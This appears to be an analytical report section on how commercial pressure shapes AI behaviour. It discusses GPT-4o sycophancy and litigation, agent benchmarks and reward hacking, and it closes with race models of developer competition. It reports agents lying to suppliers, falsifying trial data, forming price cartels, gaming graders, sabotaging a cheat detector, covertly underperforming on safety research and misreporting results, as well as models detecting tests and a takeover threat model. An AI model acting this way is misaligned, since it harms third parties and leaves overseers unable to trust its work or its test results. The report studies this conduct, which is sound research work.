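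The remaining users were strongly attached to GPT-4o. They sent thousands of messages about it during a live interview with Altman, and some tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's developer interface. Many disliked the newer models because their safeguards discouraged this kind of attachment. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve for the model as they would for a friend. A sudden withdrawal could therefore hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. This gave OpenAI a reason besides revenue to hesitate, and made the decision harder than it would have been before users became attached.

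### A corrected mistake or a limit on correction

In early May 2025, Lambert described the April update as an honest mistake in training and evaluation. People who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading companies had told Lambert that they were not thinking about user retention. OpenAI also pays for the computing that every extra message uses, and Lambert thought its culture valued useful answers more than the time people spent using the product. Much of what happened fits this view. OpenAI recognised the fault within two days, reversed the update, published a frank explanation and changed its procedures.

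Still, a company that releases whichever version brings people back most often can favour an addictive one without meaning to. Lambert's evidence is about the people who train the models, who may not be the people who decide what to launch, and it predates everything known about the Code Orange.

Withdrawing HH in April was good for both safety and business, because OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. The later episodes are more troubling because the correction was unpopular. In August, many users wanted the more flattering model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users. In October, the company treated the safer chatbot's weak appeal as an emergency. OpenAI seems to have been quicker to correct behaviour that annoyed its users than behaviour they enjoyed.

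The evidence suggests that commercial pressure delayed and narrowed the corrections but did not prevent them. OpenAI went ahead with plans to retire GPT-4o despite the protests, and there is no report that it removed GPT-5's safeguards to meet the 5% goal. The strongest evidence of commercial pressure comes from unnamed employees, although several of them gave the same account. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over testers' doubts even when usage figures were good. It could best answer the employees' account by pointing to a launch it blocked for that reason.

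### What the courts have decided

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. His parents sued that August, alleging that OpenAI had put continued engagement before his safety (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Seven more suits followed in November, including one from Brooks. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). This claim is broader than the staff accounts of the April 2025 update, because GPT-4o first appeared in ChatGPT in May 2024.

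Rulings so far have dealt with procedure. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve cases, including those of Raine and Brooks, so one judge could manage them. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another suit, over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide, because of "substantial doubt" that a related state case would resolve all the issues (Daily Journal, 2026). Neither ruling addresses whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused anyone's death.

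Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October, mainly alleging that the company had made unfounded claims about safety. They cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it was trying to increase engagement and dependency, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33 coordinated California cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of them concerns conversations in March and April 2026, after the date OpenAI had set for retiring GPT-4o.

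OpenAI argues in the California cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect it from the stricter standards of product liability. Courts have typically treated software as a service, and negligence claims will probably depend on whether the plaintiffs can prove causation, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

OpenAI's admission about the April update may be of limited help to the plaintiffs, because that version was available for only a few days. Raine's conversations about suicide began before its release, and Brooks became convinced of his discoveries after its withdrawal. Their lawyers will therefore need to show that the versions OpenAI chose to keep were also flawed.

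## Agents that learn to deceive or cheat when rewarded for results

GPT-4o learned to flatter people partly because OpenAI had rewarded it for their approval. Companies more often reward an agent for a result, such as a sale, a year's profit or a program that passes its tests, and an agent can sometimes get the result by lying or cheating. This can happen when a developer trains a model on whatever wins customers, when a business gives a finished model a target to meet, or when a developer trains a model on work that software grades automatically. Commercial pressure is the direct cause in the first two cases, but automatic grading would encourage cheating no matter who trained the model.

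### Training a model to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

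They then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
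| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter even though its posts also became more popular. In sales, misleading pitches rose by three or four per thousand. Some falsehoods were small. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone though the product description didn't mention the material, and one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

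The study's best-known figures are misleading because some pair one model's gain with another's harm. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The gain came from a version of Llama trained only on winning pitches, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from the version trained with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with increases in disinformation and populism that El and Zou measured in Qwen. The social media figures do come from a single model. The "6.3% increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests instead of half, not that sales volume rose by 6.3%.

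The result also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by a biography. The trained models won by slightly more on average. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections still rose, by averages of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell a little. A model can evidently become more persuasive without becoming less honest.

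Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they never received the products. A customer who pays for a silicone watch case and gets a plastic one can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise invented claims. This correction is weaker in elections, because a voter may never find out that a campaign claim was false. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

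### Giving a finished agent a target

Most businesses use models trained by others and give them instructions, which often include a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which the agent can't meet its target honestly. In one, it has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, or the trial may be cancelled. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file have a low enough lab result, but the agent can edit the files. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, treated the other 25 results as possible data entry errors and replaced them with lower numbers.

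The latest results cover 12 models, most of them from 2026, judged by a panel of AI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 committed intentional violations in none of its 80 runs, while xAI's Grok 4.20 committed them in 62.8% of its runs. Most models did so in at least a quarter of theirs. Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's rate rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5, and most other changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

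Each scenario had one version in which the agent was ordered to reach the target and another in which it was only told that a good figure would help, for instance by making a journal more likely to accept a paper. Across all the models, agents broke the rules in about 34% of the scenarios with an order and 29% of those without one. An agent may therefore falsify a result even if its manager never orders it to reach a target.

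When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violations, each model judged between 61% and 96% of them to be unethical. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when they prepared data for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when they did nearly the same job for a grant renewal. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that behaves well in one department will behave well in another.

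Li and colleagues designed the scenarios as stress tests with deliberate loopholes, so these rates don't estimate how often agents misbehave at work. Both versions of every scenario include a target, so the study can't show how many agents would have broken the rules without one.

A newer benchmark, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), does include this kind of comparison, but it varies the pressure to finish a job rather than a numerical target. It gave 12 open models office tasks that nobody could complete without breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a second signature. In half of the runs, the software told the agent to finish the job and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

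| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen, so ignorance doesn't explain the second row. Agents usually overrode the rule to meet the user's goal, and their most common method was to use an emergency option that the rules reserved for other situations. Half of the additional violations under pressure happened before the software had sent the agent back even once, when the only pressure came from its opening instructions to finish the job.

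Persistence is a large part of an agent's commercial value, and Lee and colleagues note that guides to writing instructions for agents recommend it. But under pressure, some models broke document rules far more often than others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so in 89.7% of tasks, and GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, in 1.0%. Employers can also easily reduce the problem by putting the important rules in the instructions, which cut gpt-oss-120b's rate to 15.5%. Agents in the test could not ask a colleague for approval, but real employers can provide that option if they are willing to pay someone to answer.

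### A year of selling drinks

Andon Labs, a company that studies AI-run businesses, tests agents over a longer period with *Vending-Bench 2*. In a simulation, a model runs a vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and deals with complaints. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results from September, averaged over six runs for each model.

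| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competitors' quotes and joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

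Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had paid, reduced them all by about a fifth and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices for months. In another run, it claimed to be paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. A real wholesaler knows the market and might not have believed the claim.

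The most profitable model was also the most honest, so an agent doesn't have to lie to do well. But honesty doesn't guarantee profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 largely stopped deceiving others as earlier Claude models had, and made less money. These results don't show whether lying helps on average, because they cover few models and those models also differ in general ability.

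The instructions also matter. In a test of Claude Opus 4.7, the model was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. Critics could fairly say that this invites ruthless behaviour, but people often give employees similar instructions and expect them to understand that fraud is excluded.

More recent scores are harder to interpret because the models may detect that the business isn't real. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It treated bankrupt suppliers and unhappy customers as possible traps, placed only small orders and came twelfth. Andon Labs has since tried a test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three leading models ran 15 online businesses for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses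 for 77 Hours* (2026). The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, so the agents had fewer opportunities to cheat people than in the simulation.

When an agent lies to a supplier, the agent's owner gets cheaper stock and the supplier bears the cost. Because this cost is an externality, the owner has little reason to complain to the developer. Even an owner who would disapprove may never read the emails that contain the lie.

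### Keeping prices high

Agents can also raise profits by not competing with each other. Economists showed this with much simpler software before businesses had AI agents. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms that set prices by Q-learning, a basic kind of reinforcement learning. Each firm's program estimates the long-run profit from each possible price, given what both firms charged in the last round. It experiments with random prices, updates its estimates and gradually settles on the prices with the highest estimated profit. The firms could not communicate, and the programs were not instructed to cooperate.

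Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as

Δ = (*π* − *π*ᶜ) / (*π*ᵐ − *π*ᶜ),

where *π* is the firms' average profit, *π*ᶜ their profit under ordinary competition and *π*ᵐ their profit if they acted as a single monopoly. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. If competition would bring in $100 and monopoly $150, they would earn between $135 and $145.

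High prices could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back over the next several rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together. But learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market where nothing else changed. Real shops could not wait that long, so they would have to train the software in a simulation first.

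Language models don't need this practice, because they have already learned a good deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had agents based on GPT-4 set prices against each other with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than competitive prices, and their written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars. The wording of the instructions affected prices considerably. Adding a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units lowered prices, though they stayed above the competitive level. A shop owner could easily write either version without realising that this hidden design choice affects what customers pay.

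In Vending-Bench's competitive version, where several models run machines at the same location, some agents have openly agreed on prices by email. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. It then broke 11 of the truces, and at one point it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, a related model, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Anthropic's newer model, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it continued to lie to suppliers. A developer that fixes the most obviously illegal behaviour may therefore leave other misconduct in place.

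### Learning to beat an automatic grader

The agents in these business tests received their targets only after training. Training can also teach a model to cheat, particularly when software grades its work.

Developers use automatic graders because people are slow and expensive. A programmer might need an hour to review a piece of code properly, whereas a computer can test it in seconds and grade millions of attempts. Software can also check whether the answer to a maths problem is correct or whether an agent has completed a form. Reinforcement learning works best where grading is this easy, and programming is one of the skills businesses pay most for.

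A test checks only what its author thought of. Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program that sorts lists, then tests it on ten lists. The model could get full marks by writing a proper program, but also by storing the ten correct answers, editing the test file, or making the program exit early with a signal that means success.

A simple calculation shows when cheating pays. Let *p* be the chance that honest work passes and *d* the chance that the grader detects a cheat. A pass earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Honest work then earns *p* on average and cheating earns 1 − *d*, so cheating earns more whenever

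*d* < 1 − *p*.

If a model can pass an easy task honestly 95% of the time, the grader only has to catch slightly more than 5% of cheats for honest attempts to earn more reward on average than cheating. On a hard task that the model passes 10% of the time, the grader has to catch more than 90%. Developers want to train on hard tasks because a model has little to learn from tasks it can already do, but these are also the tasks where cheating has the largest advantage over honest work. A trick such as exiting early may also work on thousands of different tasks, so training can reinforce it far more often than the solution to any single problem.

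The developer can penalise cheats as well as withhold the reward. If the agent loses a full point for each detected cheat, the grader in the hard example only needs to catch more than 45% of cheats. But this rewards cheats that the grader doesn't recognise. In the travel-booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, a filter similarly stopped a chatbot's lies, but the chatbot still manipulated users in subtler ways.

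### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tests also starts to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on these tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

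The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about hiding its real goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to help code a safety research project, it tried in 12% of runs to sabotage a tool for detecting cheats. Conventional safety training then made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. A company that tested it only by chatting with it would have thought the problem solved.

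Surprisingly, when the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Cheating therefore seems to lead to other misbehaviour mainly when the model understands it as forbidden. Learning to do one forbidden thing may make the model more willing to do others.

The study shows that training on ordinary commercial tasks can produce this spread. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and selected tasks where cheating would work. A developer that found and removed all such tasks from training would avoid the problem.

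### How much current agents cheat

Gray Swan (2026), a security company that publishes its results in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measured cheating across 25 scenarios in December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

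The best models rarely cheat on this test, so capable agents don't all cheat constantly. Google's Flash model cheated almost eight times as often as its Neon model, which shows that a developer's commercial position can't by itself determine how much its models cheat.

A low rate of cheating can also mean that a model has noticed the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes an environment designed to tempt Fable 5.2 into a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice told the model in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also misreported some of its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first blamed the graders for the apparent cheating. The work took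 only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. If the findings hold up, tests that a model can recognise will understate how often it cheats when working for customers.

Government testers also encounter cheating, which makes models look more capable than they are. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, models have to break into simulated systems to find hidden text. All five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In the United States, NIST, the federal standards agency, searched the records of earlier agent tests and found cases where agents had solved problems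 by looking up information they were not supposed to have. Its staff confirmed each reported case by hand but warned that the search may have missed others.

Cheating of this kind weakens control over AI at the first step, testing. Companies use test scores to decide when a model is ready, and customers use them to choose one, so a model that cheats on tests makes both decisions worse. Training makes the problem worse if developers select whichever version scores highest.

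### Poor work that nobody rewarded

Reward hacking doesn't obviously explain every case of deception. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without admitting it. Staff had seen it drop working solutions and make up obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to improve AI capabilities and about 10% when it was safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed practically no difference.

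OpenAI doesn't know the exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training contributed, but nobody intended to reward bad safety research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks seemed unpleasant out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. On this reading, the model was at fault for hiding its objection. Commercial pressure explains little of this, except perhaps through training on results, which doesn't reward a model for refusing openly.

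The case is worrying mainly because OpenAI's monitors missed most of it. Faking a test leaves evidence in the code, but an agent that does mediocre work looks like one with a difficult task. The same model was the most honest and most profitable seller on Vending-Bench, so its good conduct in business was a poor predictor of its conduct in research.

### From gaming the grader to taking control

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training from human feedback, gave a much graver interpretation at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His argument starts from the same weakness in training, which is that developers reward models for high scores instead of for being helpful, and models are learning to game the grading. A sufficiently capable model could then find that the surest way to get a high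 score is to control whatever produces it.

The cheating figures are evidence that models game their graders, and the Anthropic study is evidence that the habit can spread. Neither shows whether or when this will lead to a takeover. To take over, a model would need a goal that holds across many situations, the ability to act on it and some way to avoid correction.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes how such a goal might develop. Training favours behaviour that earns reward, but several motives could produce the same behaviour. A model might want reward on its current task, or it might want to keep its influence over what future models do. A model with the first motive would probably reveal it early by grabbing reward whenever it could. If the developer then trained against every visible sign, it might remove that motive or select for a model that behaves well because it wants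 developers to deploy it. Redwood Research considers these motives plausible but far from certain to arise. It also notes that a developer in a race may risk training the warning signs away because the alternatives are to release a visibly misaligned model or fall behind.

A careful developer can reduce this risk by keeping some of its best tests out of training and using them only to evaluate the trained model, so that they can still detect problems. But if the tests keep detecting a problem, the company has to delay the model, and commercial pressure matters most at that point.

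### Commercial pressure or ordinary training

Much of this would happen without a profit motive. Public ownership of AI development would not make grading perfect. A university or public laboratory that wanted a good programming model would also grade code with automatic tests, and its model would have the same incentive to cheat on hard tasks. El and Zou, and Calvano and colleagues, produced their results in academic settings.

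Commercial pressure influences what a grader rewards and how carefully developers check it. A laboratory without customers would have little reason to train a model to win sales pitches or to reward it for a bank balance, and less reason than a company would to tell agents never to stop. Finding the faults in a large collection of automatically graded tasks is slow and adds nothing to a product demonstration, so a company in a hurry is likely to do too little of it. This is an inference from incentives, because developers rarely publish how many faulty tasks they find or leave in.

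The market also corrects some kinds of cheating much better than others. A business that pays for working software and gets code that only passes the tests has been cheated, and it can switch to a more honest agent once it notices. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have good commercial reasons to advertise low cheating rates. But a company gains when its agent lies to suppliers or keeps prices high, and a campaign gains when its agent spreads a false story. Customers may therefore push developers towards agents that are honest with their owners and much less scrupulous with everyone else. Opus 5.5 is an imperfect example of this dishonesty towards outsiders. It would not join a cartel, but it kept giving invented price histories to suppliers, who had no say in which model they dealt with.

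## Competition between AI developers and its effect on safety commitments

A developer whose tests keep finding a problem must either delay its model or release it anyway. The choice depends partly on its rivals, because a delay loses more business when a competitor has a similar product ready. Game theory explains how this pressure can lead every firm to take risks that all of them would rather avoid. Developers' safety rules offer some evidence of whether this happens.

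### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100. Each can test its model fully or cut testing to release it sooner. If they make the same choice, they earn 50 each. If only one cuts testing, it reaches customers first and earns 80, leaving 20 for its rival. But each firm that cuts testing also causes accidents that damage trust in all AI products, which costs each firm 10.

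| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests fully | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| Firm A cuts testing | A gets 70, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B tests fully, A gets 70 by cutting tests and 50 by testing fully. If B cuts tests, A gets 30 by cutting them too and 10 by testing fully. A does better by cutting tests in either case, and so does B. Both therefore cut tests and get 30 each instead of 50, even though both managers fully understand the accidents.

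Cutting back on testing always brings a firm 30 more in sales and costs it 10 in lost trust. The firm would test fully if its own cost rose above 30, for instance because of a legal penalty. Cutting back also costs its rival 10 and may harm the public, but these are externalities, so they don't affect the firm's decision.

The firms may also test more fully if they compete repeatedly. Suppose each tests fully until the other cuts testing, and then cuts its own for good. A firm that cuts first gains 20 in that round and loses 20 in every later one, so it should keep testing fully if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if each firm can see whether the other has cut testing. It also fails if a firm expects the next model to decide the whole contest, because then there are no later rounds in which to lose.

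### A race between several teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of decisive contest as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

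A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 3, the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is worth three times as much in the race as dropping every precaution.

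Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team chooses *s*, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

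*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

with *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than that. Additional rivals lower *s* because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about the safety of the AI it would build. The advantage from cutting stays the same.

If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to catch up, and each chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead Δ over the second team limits its safety to *s* = Δ/*e*. In both cases, *s* is capped at 1. The table gives the risk of disaster when *e* = 1 and *µ* = 3.

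| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

When AI developers compete, knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities is dangerous because cutting safety helps a team most when it is weak or has a rival close behind, and a team can't identify those moments without that knowledge.

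More teams can, however, make the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At *µ* = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Public knowledge of capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge when *µ* and *e* are both low. With two teams and *µ* and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private.

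### Where the model fits and where it doesn't

Leading AI companies seem closest to the model's case of public knowledge, because they publish benchmark scores and customers can compare their products within hours of a release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In the model, such small leads make the strongest team cut safety.

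The model matches real AI development poorly in other ways. It has a single finish line, whereas companies release new AI systems every few months and can withdraw a bad one, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. The teams in the model agree about how dangerous a shortcut is. Real developers disagree, and the most optimistic will probably take the largest risks. Every precaution in the model also causes delay, but some safety work improves the product, such as training a coding agent not to fake its tests.

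The model's finding that information can make a race more dangerous applies only to what teams know about each other's capabilities. In a repeated game, firms need to know about each other's precautions to tell whether a rival has broken a commitment. Publishing a safety audit could therefore make a race safer, even if publishing a new benchmark record makes it more dangerous.

Amodei reaches a different result by assuming that the market rewards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and thinks customers and journalists can have a similar influence.

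In the two-firm game, this amounts to moving an amount *r* from a firm that cuts testing to a rival that tests fully. Cutting against a careful rival then earns 70 − *r* instead of 70, and testing fully against a rival that cuts earns 10 + *r* instead of 10. If *r* is more than 20, each firm does better by testing fully whatever the other does, and competition makes both safer. If *r* is less than 20, the firms still cut. Amodei's evidence that the effect is strong comes mainly from Anthropic's recruitment, which is little help in estimating how much revenue a careless company would lose.

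He also admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and because even Anthropic's practices are nowhere near good enough.

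The race model can quantify this disagreement. With public knowledge, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 3, adding a third team to two existing ones raises the risk of disaster from 30% to 40%. If the third team's arrival also halves the enmity between all the teams, the risk falls to 22%. Whether a careful newcomer helps therefore depends on how much it changes the other teams, and nobody has measured that for Anthropic.

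### Changes to developers' safety rules

Leading developers publish rules on which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain level of capability. These rules are the closest thing to a record of how each company expects to behave when a rival takes fewer precautions.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

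The promise to remain more protective, presumably than the rival, limits how far standards can fall. If two firms both kept it, neither could let its standards drop below the other's. The condition on overall risk is weaker, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second or third may add little risk. Each developer could honestly conclude that its own change was harmless, even if all the changes together were not. OpenAI also makes these judgements itself, when it has the most to gain from a favourable answer.

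The clause shows that OpenAI expected its competitors' behaviour to affect its own and wanted to be able to respond, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has ever weakened a safeguard because of a rival.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety considers the change a weakening, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

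In the two-firm game, a firm has an obvious reason to make such a change, because if it tests fully while its rival cuts testing, it gets the worst payoff in the table and the rival's accidents happen anyway. Amodei reasons similarly in his later essays. He argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that limiting the pace of development requires coordination between companies and eventually between governments.

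This is a reasonable argument against promising to stop alone for as long as others continue, but a weaker one for dropping every unilateral commitment. A developer could promise to pause for a fixed period, or to pause unless a named rival reached the same capability. Unlike good intentions, a published commitment also gives employees and outsiders a standard to hold the company to when a pause becomes expensive.

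### Testing time and the cost of safeguards

The Decoder noted reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, since OpenAI's revised framework relied on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, and software can do overnight what once took people weeks. But that same month, only the human testers noticed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, so a developer that automates reviews to save time can lose the checks that catch unexpected problems.

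Faster development can also make testing commitments harder to keep. According to ABC News, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If release cycles shortened to match, from six months to three, a six-week testing period would go from about a quarter of the cycle to nearly half.

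Safeguards take computing power as well as time. After a serious security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI introduced new monitoring of its models that adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for training.

OpenAI accepted this cost, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race model. It also tied its pace of development to safety more explicitly than before. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for new safeguards: the incident itself and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating, which the company had never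 given a model before, and required stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

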